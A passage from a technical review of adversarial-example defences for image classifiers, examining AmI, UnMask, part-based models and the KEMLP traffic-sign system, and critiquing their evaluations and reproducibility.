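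On CIFAR-10 photographs, altering about 40 of 7,914 neurons changed the class of an unaltered image in 5% of the altered networks on average. The figure was 34% for inputs from the L₂ version of C&W and 48% for two other attacks. The finished detector tries altered networks one at a time until it has enough evidence. It detected 90.6% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 26%, and 96.4% on handwritten digits, with a false positive rate of about 10%. Wang and colleagues count ordinary misclassified images as adversarial, so these figures are not directly comparable with AmI's.

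They explain the effect geometrically. An attack that looks for the smallest possible perturbation stops soon after crossing the boundary between two classes. Changing the network moves the boundary slightly, and an input just beyond it easily ends up back on its original side. This would explain why strengthening alone works against C&W, which minimizes the perturbation, but fails against patches and glasses, which do not have to stay close to the boundary.

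Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, left the network alone and added random noise η to the image. If y is the class that the network has chosen and z is any other class, they measure how far the noise moves the score of z relative to that of y:

g = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

Here f_z and f_y are the scores before the softmax function. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann standardise g for each pair of classes, average it over many samples of noise, and flag the image if the result for any z exceeds a threshold. The shifts tend to have no particular direction for an unaltered image, but for an adversarial one they tend to lead back towards the true class, because noise partly undoes a perturbation fitted to the image's exact pixels. Against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, the method detected 99% of adversarial inputs with a false positive rate below 1%.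 It also recovered the correct class for 92% of them.

These experiments used other networks and mostly much smaller images, so they do not prove that random changes would work as well in VGG-Face. AmI also needs only one altered copy, whereas Wang and colleagues needed 86 on average for CIFAR-10, and selecting neurons by attribute may be what makes one copy sufficient. But a high detection rate is not evidence that attributes are responsible, because noise can achieve the same rate. Even if the steered copy usually restored Isla Fisher's name to her altered photograph, that would not show that attributes were responsible, since Roth and colleagues recovered correct classes without using them. Tao and colleagues do not report how often the copy restores the right name.

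### Whose nose it is

Agreement between the two runs is weak evidence of what a decision is based on. The steered model still contains all the non-witnesses, most of them probably at close to full strength, and they outnumber the witnesses by more than forty to one. A network that recognised people entirely by imperceptible patterns in the skin could therefore give the same answer in both runs. To show that the eyes, nose and mouth are enough to identify someone, Tao and colleagues would have had to silence the non-witnesses, or at least weaken them until they contributed little.

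The check also has no information about the person the network names, such as a description of his face or a reference photograph. When VGG-Face classifies the altered photograph of Fisher as A.J. Buckley, AmI runs the network again under slightly different conditions. It does not compare the nose in the picture with Buckley's. If the answer is still "Buckley", the photograph passes, even though every visible attribute in it belongs to Fisher.

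Ordinary mistakes go undetected for the same reason. When VGG-Face confuses two people in an unaltered photograph and the steered model makes the same mistake, the detector raises no alarm. Ma and colleagues note that this is intended, since the method tests whether the two predictions agree, not whether either is correct. The CelebA result may include many such cases. Tao and colleagues chose CelebA because it does not overlap with the original dataset. If that means it shows different people, VGG-Face could not have named any of them correctly, yet AmI accepted about 91% of its answers.

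## Independent tests of the face-recognition detector

Carlini (2019) concluded in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. The detector missed untargeted adversarial inputs that were generated within a perturbation bound of 0.01 and without taking AmI into account.

The bound is on the L∞ norm. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each value in the image can change by at most 0.01, which is between two and three of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital photograph. Carlini notes that most earlier work allowed 8/255, or about 0.031, which is roughly three times as much.

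AmI therefore failed in the gray-box setting, where it had detected 94% of adversarial inputs in 2018. The two results are compatible because Tao and colleagues counted how many of 100 ready-made inputs per attack AmI flagged, whereas Carlini searched for inputs it would not flag. His result shows that such inputs exist within a very tight bound, but not how often an arbitrary attack evades detection.

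Carlini also objected that the 2018 paper has no threat model, which would state what the adversary knows and how far the adversary may change the image. Without one, readers can't tell whether a successful attack refutes the paper's claim or falls outside it. Carlini learned of the 0.01 bound only through personal communication with Tao and colleagues. None of the three NeurIPS reviewers had asked for a threat model or for a test against an adversary who knew of the detector, and one reported low confidence because they lacked expertise in adversarial methods.

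In October 2023, Ma and colleagues replied in a manuscript that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack if β, a parameter of the strengthening step, has a different value. Qian Ma withdrew the manuscript nine days after first posting it. Ma and Ye published a similar argument in 2025, with detailed results.

### Five possible outcomes

Ma and Ye classify each input by who is in the photograph, whom the original network names and whom the attribute-steered copy names. For a photograph of Isla Fisher, there are five possible outcomes:

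| Original network | Steered copy | Does AmI flag it? | Ma and Ye's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Fisher | no | true negative |
| Fisher | Buckley | yes | false positive |
| Buckley | Fisher | yes | true positive |
| Buckley | Buckley | no | false negative |
| Buckley | a third person | yes | true positive |

If the original network is wrong and the copy outputs Fisher, emphasizing the attributes has recovered the right answer, as the theory behind AmI suggests it should. If the copy outputs a third person, it is also wrong, but the result still counts as a detection because the two answers differ. A copy so badly damaged that it never identified anyone correctly would therefore have an excellent detection rate.

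Ma and Ye also define the labels in an unusual way. They call an input benign if the original network names the right person and adversarial if it names the wrong one, regardless of whether anyone has altered the photograph. They therefore count a failed attack as benign and an ordinary mistake on an unaltered photograph as adversarial.

### Rerunning the published attacks

Ma and Ye first tried to reproduce the 2018 results with the same code and data in Caffe, the deep-learning framework in which Tao and colleagues originally wrote AmI. With β at its published value of 60, detection rates ranged from 19% to 66% across six attack settings, compared with 85% to 98% in the 2018 paper. Ma and Ye then adjusted β separately for each setting until the detection rate matched the published one. The table compares their results with those that Tao and colleagues reported for the full detector and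 for each of its two halves. "First" and "next" refer to the two choices of target class.

| Attack | Published | Rerun, β = 60 | β that restores the published rate | Published, weakening only | Published, strengthening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 | 94% | 8% |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 | 97% | 19% |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 | 71% | 16% |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 | 76% | 19% |
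| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 | 86% | 46% |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 | 87% | 41% |

Across the six settings, the average detection rate fell from 91% to 44%. Ma and Ye conclude that the high published rates came from adjusting β, and criticise Tao and colleagues for not disclosing this. But in their 2018 paper, Tao and colleagues report that they chose β using 100 unaltered photographs and kept it at 60 throughout.

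The exact matches in the table are weak evidence against that account. If detection rises steadily as β falls, some value of β will reproduce almost any detection rate between the lowest and highest possible. Matching both patch results with a single value is slightly stronger evidence, but the two glasses results needed different values to reach the same 85%. The matches show that the detector is sensitive to β, but not which values Tao and colleagues used.

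The last two columns suggest that something other than a wrong β may be the cause, a possibility Ma and Ye do not discuss. In all six settings, the complete detector's detection rate in the rerun was 20 to 75 percentage points lower than that of weakening alone in 2018. A wrong β does not readily explain this gap, because β does not appear in the weakening formula, and adding strengthening to weakening increased detection in all six settings in 2018.

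The rerun's results are much closer to the 2018 results for strengthening alone. In both, the rates are highest on FGSM, followed by BIM, and lowest on the first patch setting, whereas weakening alone did best on patches. This pattern would arise if the weakening step, which includes cropping and stretching the pooling layers, had little effect in the rerun. That could happen if the released code differs from the version that produced the published numbers, or if the software runs it differently. Six rates cannot establish that weakening had little effect, but running the detector with strengthening switched off would test this directly.

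Whatever the cause, anyone who used the released code with the published settings would have had a much weaker detector than the paper describes. Tuning β separately for each attack is impractical because the operator of a face-recognition system does not know which attack is coming. A single low value such as 8 might raise all six rates to the published level or beyond, but this would help only if the detector still accepted ordinary photographs. Ma and Ye do not report false positive rates on unaltered photographs for any of the adjusted β values.

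### Does a smaller β restore detection?

The first experiment left out the C&W attacks. For these, Ma and Ye used the code that Carlini had released to generate 6,705 inputs, and ran AmI on them with β at 60 and at 5. With β at 5, a witness three standard deviations above the lowest witness activation in its layer grows by 60%, compared with 20% at the published setting. The inputs fell into the five outcomes as follows:

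| Original network | Steered copy | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 4,241 | 437 |
| right | wrong | 10 | 4,948 |
| wrong | right | 4 | 0 |
| wrong | same wrong person | 3 | 0 |
| wrong | a different wrong person | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β at 60, three inputs fooled both networks in the same way and so escaped detection. Ma and Ye reran them with β at 5, and AmI flagged all three. They call this a 100% detection rate under Carlini's experimental conditions and attribute his result to the default setting.

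The original network still identified the right person in 5,385 of the 6,705 inputs, and the right-hand column shows that AmI also flagged 4,948 of these, or about 92%. These inputs were failed attacks, so 92% is not the usual false positive rate, which is measured on clean photographs. AmI might flag a smaller share of clean photographs, since an attack can disturb an image without changing the decision. But the figure shows that AmI could hardly distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A detector that flagged 92% of its inputs at random would catch all three of the test images 78% of the time.

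The steered copy had largely stopped recognising faces. It named the right person for only 437 of the 6,705 inputs (under 7%), and it misidentified all 1,320 inputs that had fooled the original network. VGG-Face chooses among more than 2,500 people, so a copy that gives nearly arbitrary answers will almost always disagree with the original. Such disagreement could have produced all 1,320 detections without the eyes, nose or mouth contributing anything.

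The results at β = 60 are also hard to interpret, but for a different reason. They cover only 4,264 of the 6,705 inputs. Ma and Ye call these the attacks that were "carried out successfully", but the original network still identified the right person in 4,251 of them. Only the other 13 fooled it, and AmI detected 10 of those.

The other 2,441 inputs matter more. Changing β affects only the steered copy, so the original network's outputs should be the same in both columns. If Ma and Ye used the same 6,705 inputs each time, 1,307 of the missing inputs had fooled the original network, which is 99% of all the successful attacks in the set. Ma and Ye do not explain why these inputs are absent. Depending on how the steered copy classified them, the detection rate at β = 60 could be anywhere from 1% to almost 100%, so comparing the two settings cannot show how much detection improved when β fell.

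AmI flagged only 10 of the 4,251 correctly classified inputs, or 0.2%, which is another hint that the steered copy in the rerun barely differed from the original. In 2018, AmI had flagged 9.91% of clean photographs, and 2.33% with strengthening alone. One would expect it to flag photographs altered in an attempted attack at least as often as clean ones. The missing inputs could weaken this evidence, though, because 1,134 of them would also have been correctly classified, and AmI may have flagged many of those.

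The experiment does not answer Carlini's finding, even if the 1,320 detections at β = 5 are taken at face value. The three inputs on which the claim rests had got past the detector at its default setting. Ma and Ye changed the setting and tested the same inputs, but did not report searching for others that would get past the new one. The detector also caught all the other successful attacks in the set, which is some evidence in its favour, but a detector that rejects nearly every input would give the same result. It was fair of Carlini to leave β at 60, the only value that Tao and colleagues had published.

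### The charge that AmI ignored false positives

In their 2018 evaluation, Tao and colleagues reported false positive rates for two sets of clean photographs and for every reduced version of the detector. Ma and Ye also claim, incorrectly, that this evaluation was flawed because its test set contained only adversarial inputs and so overlooked false positives.

The complaint applies better to the 2025 experiments. Ma and Ye recommend that evaluations consider false positives and false negatives together, but they tested their adjusted detectors only on attack images. In the C&W experiment, they mention that the number of undetected inputs fell from three to zero, but not that the category they label "false positive" grew from 10 to 4,948. To find out whether any value of β gives a usable detector, one would have to run the released attacks and a set of clean photographs through AmI at several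 values and report both error rates for each.

### Operating systems and frameworks

Ma and Ye found that AmI's results also varied with the computer's operating system and the deep-learning framework. They counted how many of the inputs that fooled the original network AmI then flagged:

| Setup | Inputs that fooled the original network | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, PyTorch | 3 | 2 |
| Mac, PyTorch | 4 | 2 |
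| Linux, Caffe | 4 | 0 |

The rates mean very little with so few inputs, and even the counts are uncertain. For one of the Windows inputs, the two networks named different people (numbers 1550 and 1559 in the network's list), which should count as a detection under the detector's rule, but Ma and Ye counted it as a miss. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or AmI caught all three.

The individual results are more informative than the rates. In every setup, the original network mistook person 1997 for person 32. The steered copy made the same mistake in Caffe on Linux, so the attack went undetected. In PyTorch, the copy named one other person on Windows and another on the Mac, so AmI flagged the input both times. Similarly, the copy identified person 2557 correctly in both PyTorch setups but not in Caffe. If the image files were the same each time, the choice of software alone reversed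 the detector's result. However, Ma and Ye identify the inputs only by the person shown, so they may have used different altered photographs of the same person.

For two other people, persons 202 and 441, the results differed before the detector was applied. The original network recognised both correctly on Windows but misidentified both on Linux and on the Mac. Ma and Ye suggest that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy. That could explain a difference between frameworks, but not the one between Windows and the Mac, which both ran PyTorch. That difference could have come from different library versions, different ways of loading the photographs or different image files.

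The comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of the framework from that of the operating system. Ma and Ye report Caffe results only for Linux and PyTorch results only for Windows and the Mac, so any difference between Caffe and PyTorch could equally be due to the operating system. Running the same files through both frameworks on one computer would isolate the framework's effect. The current evidence shows only that a few verdicts changed when the setup changed, and how often this happens is unknown.

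Tao and colleagues have since added a PyTorch version to their public code page, but the page's description does not mention Carlini's result or the difficulty of reproducing the published rates. They do not appear to have published a reply to either, and there seems to have been no independent test of AmI since Ma and Ye's.

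## Comparing the parts in an image with the parts a class should have

Unlike AmI, UnMask checks the classifier's answer against a class-attribute table, which lists the parts each kind of object should have.

Freitas and colleagues divide the method into four steps:

1. The classifier names a class, for instance "bird".
2. The attribute extractor, a separate network, examines the same image and lists the parts it finds.
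3. UnMask looks up the parts expected of a bird and measures how similar the two lists are. If they differ too much, it flags the image.
4. If it has flagged the image, it replaces the classifier's answer with the class whose parts best match those found.

The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If R is the set of parts found and E the set expected, the similarity s and the distance d are:

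s = |R ∩ E| / |R ∪ E|,  d = 1 − s

UnMask flags the image if d is at or above a threshold t.

The paper reverses two of these rules, one in its main text and one in its algorithm. The main text accepts an image when the distance exceeds t, but the method requires flagging it, as the algorithm does. The algorithm relabels a flagged image with the class of lowest similarity instead of the highest, which the main text correctly uses. The first error was probably introduced in a revision. An earlier version of the work, *Extracting Knowledge For Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep Learning* (Freitas, Chen and Chau, 2019), accepted an image when its similarity exceeded t, and the later text seems to have replaced similarity with distance without reversing the rule.

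### What makes the distance large

The table below shows UnMask's standard bicycle example and three cases with cats. In the class-attribute table, cats and dogs share six parts (ear, eye, head, neck, nose and paw), and only dogs have a muzzle.

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Parts found | Parts expected | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, altered | bird | wheel, frame, pedals | beak, wing, tail | 0/6 = 0 | 1 |
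| Cat, altered | dog | the six shared parts | the six shared parts, muzzle | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Close-up of a cat's face, unaltered | cat | ear, eye, head, nose | the six shared parts | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Cat held by a person, unaltered | cat | the six shared parts, arm, hair, hand, mouth | the six shared parts | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.5 catches the bicycle and accepts the other three photographs, including the altered cat. Catching the altered cat would require a threshold of 0.14 or lower, at which UnMask would also flag both unaltered photographs. If cats and dogs shared more parts, the altered cat would be even harder to catch. If the extractor misses the muzzle of a real dog, it returns the same list as for a cat, and no threshold can separate a correctly classified dog from a cat misclassified as a dog.

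The last two cases raise the distance for reasons unrelated to attacks. The table lists every part a cat has, so the distance rises when some of those parts are out of view. It also rises when the picture includes parts that belong to something else. Freitas and colleagues avoided the second problem by testing only photographs that contained a single class.

They also regard confusion between similar classes as a minor problem. They argue that in many applications only serious errors matter, such as mistaking a car for a person, and the operator can choose classes that share few parts. This may be true of a camera that only has to tell cars from people, but in face recognition or traffic sign reading, the task determines the classes.

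The tests did not include bicycles, because none of the sets of classes contained them. The extractor also could not have produced that list of parts. It can detect 44 parts, including wheels and saddles but not frames or pedals, and an error in preparing the data had labelled handlebars as hands.

### The extractor and the test sets

The extractor is a Mask R-CNN, a type of network that finds and outlines the objects in an image. Freitas and colleagues trained it on PASCAL-Part, which has 9,323 photographs with 180,423 outlined parts. They merged similar parts into single categories, so 18 kinds of leg, for example, became one. On unaltered photographs, the extractor reached a mean average precision of 0.56. Missed parts and false detections both lower this score, and a perfect extractor would score 1. Freitas and colleagues consider 0.56 normal for this type of network, but it means that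 the part lists contain many errors even when the images haven't been attacked.

Freitas and colleagues used two standard networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, as the classifiers under attack, and retrained their last layers on small sets of three or five classes. They collected the test photographs from Flickr, between 2,351 and 4,129 for each set. The sets differ in how many parts their classes share. The researchers do not explain how they computed this overlap, but their percentages match the share of parts that belong to more than one class. The lowest figure, 6.89%, matches 2 of 29 parts, and the highest, 50%, matches 9 of 18.

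The average overlap in parts across a set of classes can hide a high overlap between two of them. A set with a cat, a dog and three unrelated objects could have a moderate average, yet an untargeted attack on the cat may well make the classifier output "dog", because that is often the nearest wrong class.

Freitas and colleagues used two untargeted, gray-box attacks, PGD and MI-FGSM. Both take many small steps, but each step in MI-FGSM keeps some of the direction of the earlier ones. This momentum helps the resulting images fool other networks too. They ran both attacks under the L∞ norm, with bounds of 8 and 16 brightness levels out of 255, and under the L₂ norm, with bounds of 300 and 600.

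### Detection rates

The detection tests mixed successfully attacked photographs with equal numbers of unaltered ones. With the lowest overlap, UnMask detected 96.75% of adversarial inputs at a false positive rate of 9.66%, which is close to AmI's 9.91% on different images. In the 2019 version, which used other classifiers and attacks, the figures were 92.67% and 9.67%.

Freitas and colleagues took the 96.75% from the most favourable of eight attack settings, though they call it representative. They report the area under the curve (AUC) for each setting. This is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a larger distance than a randomly chosen unaltered image, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With DenseNet121 and the lowest overlap, the AUC ranged from 0.95 to 0.969, and the 96.75% comes from the setting with an AUC of 0.969. Since the range is narrow,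 the choice of attack inflated the result only slightly, and less than the choice of classes did.

Some of the false positives may be useful. The attack behind the headline figure fooled the classifier on practically every photograph in the set, so the unaltered half of the test should include the 2% or 3% of photographs that it got wrong without any attack. When the classifier mistakes a car for a bird, the parts in the photograph don't match those of a bird, whether or not anyone altered the photograph. UnMask can therefore catch ordinary mistakes, which AmI usually cannot, but the evaluation counts these as false alarms.

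Detection got worse as the overlap rose. With three classes, it was clearly better at 6.89% overlap than at 50%, and it was also better for a set of five classes with 23.53% overlap than for the three with 50%. Freitas and colleagues conclude that overlap matters more than the number of classes. They show the higher-overlap results only as curves, so there is no detection rate to compare with the 96.75%.

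### Relabelling, and what it says about detection

Results for all four sets are available only for the last step, in which UnMask assigns a new class to a flagged image. The table shows the share of attacked photographs that ended up with the right class, averaged over the two classifiers and eight attack settings.

| Classes | Overlap | No defence | Adversarial training | UnMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
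| 3 | 6.89% | 7% | 58% | 84% |
| 5 | 23.53% | 5% | 47% | 81% |
| 5 | 29.41% | 6% | 47% | 77% |
| 3 | 50.00% | 6% | 43% | 80% |

These averages only partly support the claim about overlap. Among sets of the same size, less overlap went with higher accuracy. But the five classes with 29.41% overlap did worse than the three with 50%, and did not do better in any of the sixteen combinations of classifier and attack. More classes mean more rows that a faulty part list might match, so the number of classes probably matters for relabelling even if it matters less for detection.

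The averages also hide large differences between attacks. For ResNet50 and the set with the lowest overlap, UnMask's accuracy was 94% on unaltered photographs and 92% under the weaker L₂ attacks, but fell to 68% under MI-FGSM with a bound of 16 levels. The L₂ attacks are much gentler. If the images measured 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, an L₂ bound of 300 would allow a typical change of less than one brightness level per color value.

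The adversary did not target the extractor, so the fall to 68% shows that perturbations made for the classifier can also disturb the part lists. Freitas and colleagues suspect that the perturbations transfer from one network to the other, noting that single-step attacks transfer better. But MI-FGSM takes many steps, so its momentum more likely explains any transfer. The perturbations may also have made the image harder for any network to read, and random noise of the same size could test this.

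The stronger attack barely affected detection, though it made relabelling much less accurate. With DenseNet121 and the lowest overlap, relabelling accuracy dropped from 92% under the weaker L₂ version of MI-FGSM to 69% under the stronger L∞ version, while the detection AUC only fell from 0.969 to 0.961. Detection does not require a correct part list. If the extractor reports a jumble of parts, or none at all, the list still fails to match the wrong class, and UnMask flags the image. An extractor that failed on every perturbed image would have a perfect detection rate, as would AmI's steered copy if it never recognised anybody. The relabelling results are better evidence than the detection rates that UnMask recognises parts under attack, because a broken extractor could not restore the right class in 84% of cases.

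Running UnMask on photographs where the attack failed would show how much of the detection rate comes from disturbed part lists. In the set with the lowest overlap, PGD with the 16-level bound failed on more than a fifth of the photographs, and Freitas and colleagues excluded these from the detection test. They carried the same kind of perturbation, but the classifier still named them correctly. If UnMask flagged many of them, it would be detecting damage to the part lists rather than a conflict between the class and the parts.

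### The comparison with adversarial training

Freitas and colleagues report that UnMask was on average 31.18 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training. The gap was largest under the stronger L∞ attacks. With MI-FGSM at 16 levels, adversarially trained classifiers were right at most 3% of the time, while UnMask was right 55% to 69% of the time. Under the weaker L₂ attacks, the two were much closer, at 86% and 92% for ResNet50 on the set with the lowest overlap.

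The comparison favours UnMask in two ways. Freitas and colleagues trained the competing classifiers against changes of up to 4 levels, which had worked best overall in their trials, but attacked them with changes of up to 16. More importantly, adversarial training puts the whole defence inside the network under attack, while UnMask's defence is in an extractor that the adversary does not know about and that nobody attacked directly.

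The results also depend on how the researchers run an attack. With ResNet50, the lowest overlap and a PGD bound of 16 levels, UnMask restored the right class in 91% of cases in the 2019 version and 72% in the version a year later. Freitas and colleagues changed the step size, the number of steps and the test photographs between the two versions, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

### A partial rerun

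The closest thing to an independent test is a Leiden University master's thesis, *Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep learning* (Xiong, 2021). Xiong ran UnMask with DenseNet121 on the same four sets of classes and under the same eight attack settings. All 32 relabelling accuracies are within about half a percentage point of the published ones. The thesis contains no detection rates.

The rerun's accuracies matched the originals to within half a point on 32 measurements. Training a network twice seldom gives such close results, so the rerun probably used some of the original models or attacked images. Freitas and colleagues had released their code and data, along with the trained extractor and one trained classifier. If Xiong reused these, the thesis confirms the calculation, but it does not show that another team could build an equally good extractor from new photographs.

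Xiong also tried a different classifier, ResNet101 with four added blocks that filter noise out of the activations. The average accuracy after relabelling rose from 80.48% to 87.01%, and under MI-FGSM with the 16-level bound it rose from 61.88% to 77.42%. The extractor supplies the parts for relabelling, but the thesis describes no change to it. One explanation for the gain is that perturbations designed to fool the new classifier do less damage to the extractor. Without UnMask, the new classifier got 18% of attacked photographs right, compared with 6% for DenseNet121.

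### Putting the parts inside the classifier

UnMask leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate check. The opposite approach is to make the classifier decide from the parts alone, so that it needs no such check. *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of this kind, built from two networks. A segmenter assigns every pixel to a part or to the background, and a very small classifier identifies the object from this map alone.

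The small classifier works from a summary of the map. One design gives it a 4 × 4 grid for each part, showing roughly where the part lies. The other gives it five numbers for each part: a presence score, two coordinates for the centre, and the spread in height and width. Both designs use the position and size of the parts. UnMask uses neither, so a picture with a beak, wings and a tail scattered at random would match its list for a bird.

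Sitawarin and colleagues trained the two networks together, with a loss that combines errors in the class and errors in the part map:

L = (1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the part map. During training, the researchers altered each image to increase the classification error and required the model to still get both the class and the parts right. They also ensured that gradients could pass through every step. Otherwise, a gradient-based attack can fail for technical reasons and make a model appear more robust than it is.

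The tests used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a bound of 8 levels out of 255, and targeted the complete model, including the segmenter. The table compares the five-number design with an ordinary ResNet-50 of nearly the same size. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises the model when its predictions for an image and the altered version differ. Researchers can adjust the weight of this penalty to trade accuracy on unaltered images for robustness.

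| Training | Dataset | ResNet-50, unaltered | ResNet-50, attacked | Part model, unaltered | Part model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Part-ImageNet | 74.7% | 37.7% | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| PGD | Cityscapes | 79.5% | 68.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| PGD | PASCAL-Part | 47.1% | 37.8% | 52.2% | 38.5% |
| TRADES | Part-ImageNet | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| TRADES | Cityscapes | 96.7% | 52.5% | 97.1% | 63.0% |
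| TRADES | PASCAL-Part | 80.2% | 12.6% | 88.5% | 29.5% |

With ordinary adversarial training, the part model was about as robust as ResNet-50 and between 5 and 15 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. With TRADES, Sitawarin and colleagues matched the two models' accuracy on unaltered images as closely as they could, and the part model was then 10 to 17 points more accurate on attacked images. The part labels clearly helped, since both models had the same training images and a similar number of weights.

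The absolute numbers are less encouraging. The part model that correctly classified 90.8% of unaltered Part-ImageNet photographs did so for only 24.1% of the attacked ones. The highest figures come from Cityscapes, where the task was only to tell people from vehicles. UnMask's relabelling results look much better, but they come from different images and from attacks that did not target the extractor.

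The segmenters usually labelled more than 80% of pixels correctly in unaltered images and about 70% in attacked ones. In a successful attack, the outlines of the parts and the border between object and background stayed correct, but most of the object's pixels were labelled as parts of another class. The segmenter still found a head and legs in the right places, but labelled them as those of a different kind of animal. This bears directly on UnMask, because Freitas and colleagues had argued that an adversary would find it hard to change the class and all the parts at once. Here a single perturbation did both, even though the segmenter had been trained against attacks. The small classifier's only input is the part map, so an adversary has to change the parts to change the class, and a consistency check on the altered map would find that the two agree. Sitawarin and colleagues also devised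 attacks on the segmenter itself, one of which begins by searching for the worst possible part map.

Part-based models need part outlines for every class, which long confined them to small tasks. The Part-ImageNet results cover only 11 broad categories. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends part outlines to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 100 photographs per class and 406,364 outlines in total. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a segmenter on these and used it to label the parts in the remaining 1.2 million or so training images. They then trained a classifier against attacks, while extra layers attached to its middle were trained to predict the parts. They report that it was more robust than strong adversarially trained classifiers, against both the type of attack used in training and other types. The parts add no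 computation after training, so the finished classifier presumably produces no part list that a detector could compare with its decision.

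## Rules that link attributes to classes

UnMask's distance treats missing and extra parts alike. A written rule can distinguish them because it applies in one direction. A stop sign without an octagonal border breaks the rule "every stop sign has an octagonal border", but a different sign with an octagonal border does not. That sign breaks the converse rule, "every sign with an octagonal border is a stop sign". Each rule can also have its own weight.

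*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a traffic-sign recogniser that uses two kinds of rule. A preventive rule specifies an attribute that a class must have, so the attribute's absence counts against the class. A permissive rule specifies an attribute that is enough to establish the class, so the attribute's presence counts in the class's favour.

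### Sensors for borders and symbols

KEMLP covers 12 of the 43 kinds of sign in a German dataset, with one preventive and one permissive rule for each. All the preventive rules concern the sign's border. Six signs, including stop and yield, have a border that no other sign in the set shares, so their permissive rules use the border too. The other six have borders that are not unique, and their permissive rules use what is inside the border: the digits 20, 50 or 120, an arrow, or a blank circle.

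Some of these rules hold only because the set of signs is small. Germany puts the same red triangle around many warning signs, so the triangle identifies a construction sign only in a set without the others. Gürel and colleagues chose 12 signs because all 43 would have required many more rules and detectors.

Eighteen small networks, called sensors, supply the attributes. A conventional segmentation algorithm called GrabCut first separates the sign from the background. For a border sensor, the program then keeps only the border pixels, and the network checks, for instance, whether they form an octagon. For the symbols, an edge filter traces the outlines before a network reads them.

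Gürel and colleagues trained two sensors to detect the octagon. For the permissive sensor, they penalised false alarms much more heavily than misses, so when it reports an octagon, there probably is one. They did the reverse for the preventive sensor, so when it reports no octagon, there probably is none.

### When the octagon overrides the classifier

KEMLP combines the main classifier and the sensors in a factor graph, a probability model made of terms that each link a few variables. Take the question of whether a sign is a stop sign, with o = 1 for yes and o = 0 for no. Let s be the main classifier's answer, p the permissive sensor's report and q the preventive sensor's report, each 1 or 0. Then

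P(o) ∝ exp( b_o + w_s·[o = s] + w_p·[p ⇒ o] + w_q·[o ⇒ q] )

A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false, and an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side false. Subtracting the exponent for o = 0 from the one for o = 1 gives

Δ = b + w_s·(2s − 1) + w_p·p − w_q·(1 − q),  P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The classifier always pushes the decision one way or the other. The permissive sensor affects it only when it reports an octagon, and the preventive sensor only when it reports no octagon. The table uses invented weights: 2 for the classifier, 3 for the permissive sensor, 2.5 for the preventive sensor, and b = 0.

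| Sign | Classifier | Permissive sensor | Preventive sensor | Δ | P(stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, unaltered | stop | octagon | octagon | 5 | 0.99 |
| Stop sign with stickers | not stop | octagon | octagon | 1 | 0.73 |
| Stop sign with stickers, border partly hidden | not stop | none | octagon | −2 | 0.12 |
| Speed-limit sign, altered | stop | none | none | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Stop sign, unaltered but badly segmented | stop | none | none | −0.5 | 0.38 |

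The sensors override the classifier in the second row because 3 is more than 2, and in the fourth because 2.5 is more than 2. If the classifier's weight were 4, its decision would stand in both rows. In the last row, GrabCut cuts out the wrong region of a genuine stop sign, so KEMLP receives the same evidence as in an attack and discards a correct answer.

Gürel and colleagues learn the weights from data. The main classifier is right on more than 99% of unaltered signs, so ordinary training would give it a weight that no sensor could outweigh. They therefore flip its output at random in a fixed share of the training examples. A larger share makes the trained system rely more on the sensors.

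### What the accuracy theorem assumes

Gürel and colleagues prove a lower bound on KEMLP's average accuracy over any mix of unaltered and adversarial images. The bound approaches 100% as the number of sensors grows, provided two main conditions hold. First, within each class, the main classifier and all the sensors must make errors independently of one another, on both unaltered and adversarial images. Second, the sensors must push the decision in the right direction more often than in the wrong one.

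In the simplest case there are n sensors of each kind, all equally good, and attacks do not affect them. If α is how often a sensor pushes the right way when it should, and ε how often it pushes the wrong way when it should do nothing, accuracy is at least

1 − e^(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, one sensor of each kind guarantees 72%, and five of each kind guarantee 99.8%. With weaker sensors (α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4), five of each kind guarantee only 33%, but fifty of each kind guarantee 98%.

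A second theorem gives a condition under which KEMLP must be more accurate than the main classifier alone. The traffic-sign system does not meet this condition. For the yes-or-no question of whether a sign is a stop sign, the system has one sensor of each kind. The ordinary classifier was right on all the unaltered stop signs and on 5% of those with stickers, and for a classifier with that accuracy the condition requires at least five perfect sensors of each kind. KEMLP still did better, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the proof does not explain why.

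Independence is also doubtful in practice. Both octagon sensors receive their pixels from GrabCut, so one bad segmentation can cause errors in both. Seventeen of the eighteen sensors share the main classifier's architecture, which may help a perturbation transfer from one to another.

### Results by type of attack

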